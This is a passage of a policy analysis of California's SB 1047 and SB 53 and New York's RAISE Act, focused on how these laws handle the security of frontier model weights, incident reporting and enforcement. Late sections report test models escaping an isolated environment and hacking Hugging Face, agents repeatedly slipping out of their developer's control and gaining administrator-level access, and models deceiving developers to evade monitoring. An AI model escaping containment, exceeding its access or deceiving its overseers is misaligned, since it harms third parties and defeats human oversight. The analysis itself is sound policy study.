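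The change to official guidance mattered more. The April version of the bill would have let the planned Frontier Model Division issue specific requirements under the security duty, and developers would have had to implement them. A determined official could have made RAND's list of controls for SL3 compulsory. The June amendments changed "implement" to "consider", and the August amendments removed the Division and left guidance to the existing Government Operations Agency. Writing for the sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin explained that stakeholders had worried about "excessive institutional overhead".

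Two changes strengthened verification under the bill, though they are easy to miss in accounts of how it was watered down. The audit became compulsory and was then brought forward by two years, and the state would have written binding rules for auditors.

### If nothing is stolen

Suppose a developer spends $200 million on computing power to train a covered model. Hundreds of employees and contractors share one administrator password for the cluster, and nobody records who copies files. If an auditor discovers this in 2026 and no one has taken anything, could the Attorney General act?

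The developer would have broken the law on the first day of training, even if nothing had been stolen, because the bill required it to have reasonable protections in place by then. If its published protocol had promised individual accounts and access logs, the developer would also have broken its duty to follow that protocol.

The Attorney General would have had difficulty getting a fine. The bill allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power for a first violation, here $20 million, and up to 30% for a later one. But the violation had to cause death, injury, damage or theft, or amount to "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". A shared password alone would probably not have met that test, though evidence that a hostile group was already inside the network and that the model was dangerous might have.

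The better course was to ask for a court order to fix the access controls, or for a declaration that the developer was breaking the law. The bill's final text allowed both for any violation. But as Calvin noted, California courts grant an injunction only if the wrongful act threatens irreparable injury. The theft of model weights is an unusually clear case of such injury, because the developer can never get every copy back.

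Under the vetoed bill, the Attorney General could have sued over inadequate protection without waiting for harm, but probably only for an order, not a fine. Under the April version, the Attorney General could have sought a fine straight away but would have needed harm or imminent risk to get an order.

The August change removed much of the financial reason to improve security in advance. A careless developer could have waited for the auditor to complain, and then for a judge to act, before spending anything. After a theft, however, the developer could have been fined, because "theft or misappropriation of property" was one of the harms that allowed a fine, and the state could also have sought damages.

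### The objections

The most heated argument was over open-weight release. The California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly committee that the bill would discourage developers from publishing weights, because they would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for uses they could not control. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued similarly in Fortune about a "kill switch."

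The sponsors and the committee had a good answer to objections about shutdown. After the June amendments, a developer had to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled, and the committee assured open-source programmers that downloaded models would contain no "immutable kill switch". In August, Wiener added a permanent rule that anyone who spent less than $10 million modifying an existing covered model would have no duties as a developer.

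The security clause would not have stopped developers from publishing weights, because it covered only copies under their control. The objection still had some force, because the final bill also banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. A company that publishes weights can't stop others from training the safeguards away, so it would have found it harder to show that a potentially dangerous model was safe to release. The committee reasonably defended the ban as one for extreme cases, but the ban would have fallen more heavily on open-weight developers than on their competitors.

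The Chamber also called the requirements "vague and impractical, if not technically infeasible", and said the penalties for getting them wrong were harsh. Calvin replied that reasonable care, meaning the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation, is the most common standard in existing liability law. Courts apply that standard every day, but they have centuries of cases about vehicles and surgeons to guide them and none about model weights. An expert agency was the obvious way to define reasonable security, but complaints about bureaucracy had helped to get the proposed agency removed from the bill.

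The Chamber feared that the cost of compliance would hurt start-ups, and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, predicted that the bill would entrench the largest companies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered that the requirements were "not onerous", since they applied only above $100 million in computing costs and broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow. This was a persuasive defence against the charge of excessive burden, but it also implied that the bill would add little spending at any company that did follow those procedures.

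The bill also raised the question of whether a state should regulate security against foreign espionage, which is normally a federal concern. The Chamber warned of inconsistencies with federal rules, while the Action Fund argued that the nation's security could suffer if California failed to act. The bill would not have applied where it conflicted with federal law or the terms of federal contracts. A state attorney general would still have had to judge defences against foreign intelligence services without access to most of the secret information about those services. Neither side seems to have discussed this practical difficulty much.

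### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, dated 29 September, Newsom (2024) rejected the objection that California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wanted safety protocols and enforceable consequences.

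The governor gave other reasons for the veto. He argued that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to basic functions without considering whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

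These reasons have little to do with model theft. What a thief can do with stolen weights depends on the model's abilities, regardless of where the developer meant to deploy it. The point about smaller models is more relevant, because a small model designed for biology might well be worth stealing, but it is a reason to protect more models, which Newsom did not propose. Astral Codex Ten called the reasoning insincere and doubted that anyone believed the bill regulated too few models. Astral Codex Ten was a disappointed supporter of the bill, but it is hard to find opponents who had asked for wider coverage. Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations", as quoted in TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. CalChamber thanked the governor and said the bill would have stifled innovation.

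### What the campaign got without a law

The veto ended the campaign's best chance of making developers spend more on security. What remained was indirect and harder to value.

The campaign forced companies and public figures to take sides. Elon Musk and his company xAI supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that the eminent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also supported it. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* credited Anthropic with the August amendments. If that is right, weaker enforcement was one of the concessions made for the company's support.

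These positions showed future campaigners where resistance would come from. But they concerned the whole bill, and no company had to reveal how well it guarded its weights or which class of attacker it could stop. Companies could also support or oppose the bill without spending anything on security.

A more lasting result was an expert panel. On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that leading figures in AI would help the state design safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Li led the panel with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then head of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Supporters of SB 1047 were suspicious of Li, who had opposed the bill and founded a start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, another opponent.

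The panel proved more useful to SB 1047's supporters than they had feared. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), published in June 2025, endorsed a "trust but verify" approach. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety and security practices, and favoured outside evaluations, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful incidents. The writing group even included Deborah Raji, a critic of the safety movement's funders. The panel took no position on any particular bill, but its report gave legislators a respectable basis for a new one.

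It was a basis for disclosure, however, and the panel did not propose a level of security that developers must reach. Its advice resembled the policy analyst Dean Ball's suggestion, made after the veto, to break SB 1047 into smaller pieces such as audits, whistleblower protections and transparency requirements.

SB 1047 also gave other legislators a text they could adapt. By the time the panel reported, legislators in New York and Illinois were considering bills that would require published safety and security protocols and yearly outside audits. Wiener returned with SB 53, which kept the published protocol, the whistleblower protections and the duty to report stolen weights. It dropped the compulsory shutdown capability, the ban on releasing dangerous models and the duty to have reasonable security in place before training. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB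 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill as narrower than its predecessor and notes that it "does not prescribe any particular standards".

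## California's SB 53: publishing a security plan and keeping to it

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Since January 2026 the act has required the largest AI developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover the protection of model weights, but the act sets no minimum standard.

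These duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimated that about five to eight companies qualify, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. A frontier developer with less revenue must publish a short report when it releases a model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't need a security plan. A well-funded laboratory with no product to sell could therefore train one of the most capable models without telling anyone how it protects the weights.

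### One clause on model weights

The published plan, called a "frontier AI framework", must cover ten subjects. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the seventh is "Cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. The developer must describe how it "approaches" this subject. Other subjects, such as the use of industry standards and outside assessors, relate to security, but this is the only one about protecting weights.

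The word "unreleased" could describe either the weights or the model. If it describes the weights, the clause covers every model whose weights the developer keeps to itself, including one that millions of people already use through a website. If it describes the model, the duty ends at launch, and the framework need not mention the weights of the company's commercial models. The first reading makes much more sense, because launching a chatbot doesn't make its weights less worth stealing. It also has some support in the record. The bill analysis in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) refers simply to safeguards for "model weights", and courts must interpret the act liberally to serve its purposes. But a developer that wanted to disclose less could argue for the second reading.

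On either reading, the clause concerns changing or moving the weights, so it may not cover an outsider who uses a restricted model through a contractor's account, as happened with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It also does not cover distillation, source code, training data or algorithmic methods.

How much must a developer promise? Compare two invented passages:

- "We protect unreleased weights with safeguards proportionate to the risk."
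- "Nobody can copy unreleased weights without approval from two colleagues, and an outside firm tests this control every six months."

Both describe an approach to security, so both probably satisfy the clause. But only the second developer can easily get into legal trouble, because it will have failed to comply with its own framework if the outside firm arrives after eight months. The first has promised almost nothing that a court could test, so a cautious lawyer would advise the second to write more like the first.

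The committee acknowledged that developers need only set out "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The act's opening findings mention the need for "due care" in proportion to the risks, but findings impose no duty.

### What a developer may black out

A developer may redact whatever it must to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

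Some redaction is necessary because a detailed public account of a company's defences would help attackers. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet wanted to go further. They argued in a joint letter that developers should not have to disclose sensitive information at all, which would spare them from justifying redactions. As the act stands, the security section is likely to be one of the least informative parts of any framework.

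The developer presumably still has to keep the promises it redacts, because it must comply with the whole framework, not only the published part. But someone has to see the full text to notice a breach of those promises. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General demand the full text. SB 53 has no such clause, so the Attorney General has to rely on general investigative powers.

### Weakening the plan

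Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. A developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act sets no standard for the justification, and nobody has to approve the change.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that a company can discard a commitment by publishing an updated policy. That is right, and the 30 days allowed for publishing a change add a further difficulty. For example, a developer's framework might require two people to approve any copying of weights. If managers drop that rule on 1 March to speed up research, an employee copies the weights alone on 15 March, and the company publishes its new framework on 30 March, it is unclear whether the company broke the law on 15 March.

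The Attorney General could argue that the published version binds the developer until a new one replaces it, or that leaving the old promise on the website was misleading. The developer would reply that the act expressly allows 30 days to publish a change. The act's text doesn't settle the question.

Companies need some freedom to revise their plans because attackers' methods change. Publication mildly discourages them from weakening those plans, since journalists, rivals and employees can compare the old and new versions. But a developer willing to accept the embarrassment can still reduce its own legal duty at any time by revising its plan.

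### A theft that nobody has to report

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and the developer found out, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft. The law's shorter, 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury applies only to events that meet the definition of a critical safety incident. The developer would have to report the theft if someone later used the stolen copy to hurt people, but a warning would be much less useful by then, and the developer might never learn that its model was involved.

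The act treats deception by a model more strictly. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, the developer must report it to the state even if nobody is hurt. Senator Scott Wiener's office called this requirement a world first in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release issued while the bill awaited signature. Oddly, a developer may therefore have to report a model's deception but not a foreign government's theft of the same model.

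### Insiders, false statements and fines

California has no inspector to check on developers, so it depends heavily on their employees. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. For this protection, the act uses a wider definition of an incident that includes a theft of weights causing loss of property. A security engineer who guards the weights is therefore very probably protected.

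Such an engineer may report a violation of the act to the Attorney General or a federal authority without having to show that anyone is in danger. If the employer retaliates, the engineer need only show that the report contributed to the employer's decision. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

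Contractors get none of this protection. The committee noted that those left out include auditors and red-teamers, the specialists companies hire to attack their own systems. These are the people most likely to discover that a developer's security is worse than its framework suggests.

The ban on false statements could matter more than the security clause. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, and a large developer also may not make one about its compliance with its framework. A company could publish a vague plan and still break the law by claiming elsewhere to have protections it lacks. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

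A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. That maximum is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to it, and less than a handful of senior security engineers would cost in a year. SB 1047's fines could have been many times larger, but only after harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 doesn't require harm, so the Attorney General could sue a developer for ignoring its own access rules before anyone exploited the lapse. The act does not say how many violations a developer commits by ignoring one rule for six months.

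### How the bill shrank

The bill had once been stronger. The Senate passed it by 37 votes to 0, and the Assembly committee approved an earlier version by 10 to 0. By the time the committee considered it again on 11 September 2025, legislators had made these changes:

| | Earlier version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Revenue of a "large" developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
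| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Reportable incidents | More categories that required no harm | Harm required in three of four categories |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Certain employees only |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the earlier version would also have let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covered. Under the final law, the Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations about coverage, and the Legislature decides whether to change it.

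The committee attributed the cuts to "opposition concerns" without saying who had asked for each one. In their letter, the three industry groups thanked Wiener for the improvements but attacked the $500 million threshold, arguing that a rule based on a company's size would miss small developers with dangerous models, such as China's DeepSeek. They therefore probably hadn't asked for the higher figure. The higher threshold most obviously helped developers with revenues between $100 million and $500 million, though that doesn't prove those developers lobbied for it.

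The groups still objected to the fines, complaining that even the reduced maximum could be imposed for "a possible paperwork error." They asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before any penalty, but didn't get this grace period.

Dropping the audits was the most important change for security, because auditors would have checked whether developers followed their plans. Newsom's expert panel had called for independent verification. But the audits would not have begun until the law was four years old, so dropping them has made no difference yet.

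Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the committee's list of supporters. Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, and labour unions and the University of California also backed it. In its letter, Anthropic welcomed disclosure in place of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and said that it and many competitors already followed the practices the bill required. It argued that without a law, developers might cut back their safety programmes to compete. This is a fair argument for making voluntary promises binding, but it is weaker when a company can rewrite its promise.

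Accounts of OpenAI's position differ. Brookings reported that OpenAI and Google had not opposed the law, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) calls it a law that OpenAI once fought. Neither company is on the committee's list of opponents, which consists of trade and business groups. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI lobbied against the bill without registering a formal position.

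### The first year

Few of the covered companies had to write a security plan from scratch. METR had already counted eleven whose published safety policies dealt with securing model weights, and Wiener's office had promoted the bill as a way of writing voluntary commitments into law. The main change was that a company could now be fined for breaking those commitments, when before it had risked only embarrassment.

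California has yet to settle how specific those promises must be. The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state faces in implementing the law. Wiener's office had described the disclosures as "more high level" than the private ones the EU requires. A developer can also comply while admitting gaps in its security, as Anthropic did in its August 2026 risk report. Such admissions are useful, but SB 53 does not require the developer to close the gaps.

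Under SB 53, the public gets little information about incidents. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to produce its first anonymised summary of them until 2027. The Attorney General's summary of whistleblower reports follows the same timetable.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, made an early accusation of breach against OpenAI over its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), the group said the model had reached the "high risk" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework, and that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards that the framework called for against deception and sabotage by the model.

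OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model could also act autonomously over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

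The accusation was about a model's behaviour, but one about stolen weights would be difficult for the same reason, which is that the company accused of breaking the promise also wrote it and benefits if the wording is unclear. Misreading its framework in good faith would not by itself excuse OpenAI, because the good-faith exception covers only false statements. But a court would first have to decide what the framework required. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

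In a much more serious event in July, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. KQED reported that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon afterwards.

Even so, the state said the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Wiener argued that Newsom should have accepted the original bill.

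Constantin reports that in August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development. But its definition of a serious incident covered only conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential information. Under that definition, OpenAI would not have to report a spy stealing its own weights.

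### The Attorney General's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta was already building an AI accountability programme in February, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). After the Hugging Face attack, his office announced a formal investigation, and at the end of September it served a subpoena on OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Cheng reported in *Rob Bonta* (2026) that Bonta was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic.

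On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed by the California Attorney General's Office, alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate monitoring, misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. It cites OpenAI's admission that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, the kind of access a thief of model weights would want. According to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

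The complaint's caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, both much older than SB 53, but does not cite SB 53. The choice is understandable because SB 53's penalty clause provides only for a fine, while Bonta also wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI operates. A nuisance claim also doesn't depend on what OpenAI promised in its framework. But the outcome is awkward for the campaigners, because a major lawsuit over a frontier developer's security rests, at least judging by its caption, on laws they had no part in passing.

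SB 53 might still help in such cases, because requiring developers to publish their safety promises gives prosecutors more statements to compare with the developers' conduct. But OpenAI was publishing such promises before any law required it.

The complaint also states that subpoenas from Bonta's office produced only some public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that account is accurate, general investigative powers are a poor substitute for a clear right to see an unredacted security plan.

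### Whether evidence should come first

Americans for Responsible Innovation calls SB 53 a good first step but opposes using it as the model for a federal law. It mainly objects that nobody systematically checks whether developers keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Even with such checks, a company could lawfully commit to almost nothing. The group prefers a duty to have reasonable protections, and federal power to set standards and update the law. It quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

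The group also objects that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use. This objection is slightly overstated, because a developer whose framework promises to act must keep that promise. But the criticism about emergencies is sound. If officials learned that a hostile state was copying a dangerous model's weights, SB 53 would not let them order the developer to disconnect its servers.

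Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend the law as a way to gather evidence. They argue that AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench ineffective practices, while waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies verify the companies' claims. This is the "trust but verify" approach of Newsom's expert panel. The results are supposed to inform later and perhaps stricter laws.

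There is a good case for waiting to require specific controls at the higher levels of security, because experts disagree about those levels and a mandatory list written in 2025 might have made companies buy the wrong things. But experts largely agree about the basic protections, so uncertainty is a weak reason for having no minimum.

The larger difficulty is that SB 53 produces very little evidence about security. Developers can redact the details of their defences, nobody inspects those defences, and developers don't have to report a theft that injures no one. The public learned from the Financial Times, not from any disclosure under SB 53, that outside assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3. The Carnegie report accepts part of this criticism and calls on California to strengthen its capacity for evaluating AI systems and ensure that the government receives enough information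 about serious incidents.

In keeping with the evidence-first approach, California could amend SB 53 to require developers to confidentially report every known theft of frontier model weights, whether or not it has hurt anyone. This would impose no security standard and require no new technology, and it would give legislators a count of known thefts before they decided how much protection to demand.

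## New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law of 2026

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a much stronger bill than SB 53. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have obliged the largest developers to put reasonable protections around their models, with fines of up to $30 million for those that didn't. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, but only after winning agreement to rewrite it. The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 is largely a copy of SB 53, with a better-equipped regulator. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a similar law that also requires a yearly outside audit, which California and New York do not.

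### The standard New York passed

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the bill. The text that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, whatever their revenue. Before deploying a model, such a company had to implement a written "safety and security protocol". It had to describe, among other things, "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" that, if successfully implemented, would reduce the risk of unauthorised access, "including by sophisticated actors", leading to critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

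The act set a minimum security standard, though less directly than SB 1047 did. Part of the standard was inside a definition, which is an odd place for it. A document describing unreasonable protections would not have met that definition, and the developer had to implement what the document described, so the act required more than a document, though a developer's lawyer might have argued otherwise. A separate clause also required "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm".

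The act was stricter than SB 1047 about fines. Under the final text of SB 1047, a developer whose staff shared one administrator password would probably have faced only a court order until a theft occurred. New York's Attorney General could have sought a court order and a fine of up to $10 million as soon as that developer deployed the model, and up to $30 million for a later violation. The Attorney General could also have demanded the whole protocol, with only the redactions federal law required. Developers had to review their protocols every year in light of "industry best practices", so the standard might have risen as the more careful companies improved.

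The act's main weakness was that the duty began at deployment, whereas SB 1047's would have begun before training. An earlier version of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, would have required a company to have a protocol before it started training its first models of this kind. It also required a yearly outside audit and protected whistleblowers. Legislators removed all three provisions before passing the bill. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, incorrectly lists the audit and the whistleblower protection among the provisions that the governor's amendments removed.

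Developers would have had 72 hours to report a theft of weights that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Gounardes's office promoted this requirement in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* gave the theft of a dangerous model by a malicious actor as an example of what companies would have to disclose.

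### The governor's bargain

Hochul did not decide on the bill for another six months. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Washington group that found SB 53 inadequate, was still promoting the bill in November as a better model for Congress. The group argued in its paper that a duty to have reasonable protections gave the public some recourse against companies that failed to protect it. In December, more than 150 parents wrote to Hochul asking her to sign the bill unchanged.

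The AI Alliance, an industry group whose members include Meta and IBM, told legislators the bill was unworkable. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), Gounardes's office complained of "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms." That is a sponsor's description of the opposition, and lobbying totals don't show which company asked for which change.

A New York governor who dislikes part of a bill can agree to sign it if legislative leaders promise to pass a second bill, called a chapter amendment, that makes the changes the governor wants. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless California's text replaced all of it. Bores negotiated a compromise that adopted much of the California law but kept several of New York's own provisions.

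When Hochul signed the bill, she objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine quotes the memorandum in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The complaint has some merit, but a regulator could have spelled out what was reasonable. The amendments created a regulator but also removed the reasonableness standard.

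*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the second bill's introduction to 6 January, its passage by the second chamber to 11 March and Hochul's signature to 27 March. The original act was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which by a literal count was 19 March. New York therefore seems to have had a minimum standard for frontier AI security in force for about a week before the amendments postponed the act to 2027.

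### The two texts compared

The amended act, also on the New York State Senate website, repeals and replaces the entire earlier text.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security duty | Implement a protocol with "reasonable" protections | Describe "in detail" how the company secures unreleased weights, and follow that description |
| Companies fully covered | Over $100 million spent on computing power for training | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
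| Dangerous models | No deployment at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Theft of weights that injures nobody | Report within 72 hours if it increases the risk of critical harm | No report |
| Unredacted security plan | Attorney General may demand it | No express right to see it |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders | Yes | Not in the act |
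| Regulator | Existing emergency services division | New office with power to write rules |

The amended clause on weights is identical to the one in SB 53, including the ambiguous "unreleased", but the introduction to the list is slightly stronger. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires a description "in detail" of how it "handles" them. Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, thinks the change of verb may make no practical difference (*Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). The words "in detail" probably matter more, because a promise of "safeguards proportionate to the risk" may satisfy California's law but is not a detailed description.

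Some lawyers see less of a gap between the two versions. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* reports that Borgia, a partner at Davis Wright Tremaine, thinks the old protocol and the new framework have a lot in common conceptually. Their contents are similar, since a company would describe its access controls, tests and responsible managers in either one. But an honest description of poor controls would have been evidence of a violation under the first text, while it complies with the second.

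The amendments also dropped a clause on distillation. The original act treated a smaller model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing power for it cost more than $5 million. Companies often sell such models because they are cheaper to run, and a good one keeps much of the larger model's ability. The amended act counts only the computing power used in training, so it may not cover a valuable distilled model.

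The amended act appears to remove court orders as a remedy, but this is uncertain. Gluck's comparison lists them among the Attorney General's remedies, although the act's section on violations provides only for fines. The act also preserves remedies under other laws, and an older New York statute lets the Attorney General seek an injunction against a business that repeatedly breaks the law. A prosecutor who wants a court order may have to rely on an older law, as in California's suit against OpenAI.

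New York kept its 72-hour reporting deadline, while California allows 15 days. The clock starts when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe so. The shorter deadline would be a real improvement for security if the act had also kept its original definition of an incident. But the amended act copies California's definition, which counts a theft of weights only if it results in death or injury. Developers therefore no longer necessarily have to report the kind of incident that Gounardes's office gave as an example in June.

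Gounardes's release nevertheless called the signed law "nation-leading" and said it set "a new floor for AI safety". That somewhat overstates what the law does for security, since the agreed amendments removed the only minimum security requirement. The release is more accurate about what New York added to California's law. The main addition, according to the New York State Senate, is a dedicated office, funded by fees on the developers, to enforce the law and issue rules.

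### A regulator that developers pay for

The new office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. It is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A large frontier developer must file a statement with the office and pay its share of the office's costs before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York.

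The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but nothing about security. The act gives the office no power to refuse a company that files and pays, so the process is registration rather than licensing. A company that fails to file on time can owe $1,000 a day, a trivial sum for a business with $500 million in revenue.

The charge for running the office could be larger than the fines. If New York's office cost $9 million a year and was funded equally by six companies (a number within Brookings' estimate for California), each would owe $1.5 million, more than the maximum fine for a first violation. The law would compel that spending, but the money would pay for officials, and it would improve the protection of model weights only if those officials made the companies act.

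The department's record makes this plausible. Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as a leader in cybersecurity regulation and enforcement for almost a decade. Its cybersecurity rule, in force since 2017, sets a minimum standard of the kind cut from the RAISE Act. Financial companies must use measures such as multifactor login and penetration testing, appoint someone responsible for security, report incidents within 72 hours and certify compliance every year. The department regulated more than 3,000 financial firms in 2024, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Updates Financial Services Cybersecurity Regulation to Address AI Risks* (2024).

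The department enforces that rule itself, by examining companies and negotiating penalties. In 2023 the consumer lender OneMain agreed to pay $4.25 million over failings that included letting administrators share accounts. In January 2025 PayPal agreed to pay $2 million over lapses that had exposed customers' Social Security numbers. Both penalties were modest for such companies, but officials based them on specific weaknesses that they could check against a written requirement.

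The RAISE Act gives the department much less power. Only the Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking its own framework, and the act does not expressly let the office inspect a data centre or interview engineers. The office can levy penalties only over registration and unpaid charges.

### Could the office write security rules?

The act authorises the office to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The office may consider further reporting and publication requirements, such as providing information after an incident and sending frameworks to the office. California's regulator has no comparable power.

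The office could very probably use this to make the security section of a framework more informative. It might define "in detail" so that a developer has to state which class of attacker it can stop, how many people can copy the weights and when an outside firm last tried to break in. It could also ask for the unredacted framework in confidence. Because a developer must comply with its own framework, the Attorney General could enforce each added detail. A developer that can stop only amateurs would have to say so in its framework, but would not break the law by doing so.

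A rule requiring developers to report every theft of weights would be more open to challenge. The act's wording favors the office, since the power to add reporting requirements seems wide enough and the list of examples is expressly not exhaustive. But a developer would have a stronger argument from the act's history, because the legislature enacted a duty to report thefts that injure nobody and then repealed it.

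The office probably could not order developers to keep weights on isolated networks or adopt RAND's controls for SL3. The amended act contains no duty to protect weights adequately, so such a rule would not implement any part of it. New York's courts have also stopped agencies from settling policy questions that legislators left unresolved. In 1987 the state's highest court struck down a smoking ban that a health agency wrote after the legislature failed to pass one.

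Governor Hochul takes a broader view of the state's powers. In September 2026 she said that New York could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). If the office can require a shutdown mechanism, it can presumably require security for model weights too. But it is hard to find that power in an act about describing and reporting, and a company facing an expensive order would have a strong reason to challenge it in court.

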